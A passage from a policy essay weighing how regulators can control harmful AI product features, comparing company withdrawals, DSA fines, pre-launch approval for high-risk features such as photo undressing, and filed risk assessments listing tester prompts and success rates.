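The comparison is somewhat unfair to regulators, because a company can turn off its own product on suspicion alone, while a regulator has to hear the other side and prove its case to a court. The comparison also includes only companies that did act. Regulators matter most when a company refuses to act, and with Grok the company took nine days to introduce its first restriction and then left gaps in the second.

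A fine imposed long after a launch can also affect the next one. The maximum under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover, which is enough for a company's lawyers to pay attention to even a small new feature. But a decision two years later does almost nothing about a feature that is already causing harm. To prevent harm in the first week, a regulator has to act before launch or use emergency powers straight after it.

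### Should a regulator approve features first?

One reason to require approval before launch is that even a fast withdrawal can't recall copies already made. An outside reviewer also has no bonus that depends on the launch, and the head of product can't overrule them. Many countries already require approval for new medicines, whose makers know the most about them and gain the most from selling them.

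The main objection to government review is the number of features. If each review took two working days, a government would need about 20 full-time reviewers for Microsoft alone, and they would spend much of their time on minor features such as buttons that shorten emails. A backlog would also delay useful features, such as one that describes to blind users what is in front of them. Incident databases don't record the harm caused by such delays.

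Approval could also fail the same way as internal review. A government tester whose test list left out fake places would have passed the Earth button, and Google could then have told critics that the state had approved it. The regulator would have to check every later change to a feature's instructions, or its approval would soon be out of date.

I think approval makes sense only for a narrow group of features where the harm is serious, well known and easy to test. Editing photos of real people is a good candidate. A regulator could try a few hundred requests to undress someone, using pictures of consenting adults, and get a fairly clear answer within days. Fake satellite pictures are a worse candidate because their danger depends heavily on context.

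For other features in very popular products, a better rule would extend the one used against TikTok beyond social networks to products such as Google Earth. The company would file a short assessment before launch, and the regulator could suspend the feature within days if the assessment was missing. The assessment should include the prompts that testers tried and how many worked, to make it harder to call an obvious danger a "low risk item". A regulator could then repeat a sample of the prompts in an afternoon and suspend the feature if the results were very different.

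Companies would object that publishing the prompts helps forgers, which is a good reason to give the prompts only to the regulator. Companies might also bury the important result in hundreds of pages, and a five-page limit would help prevent that.
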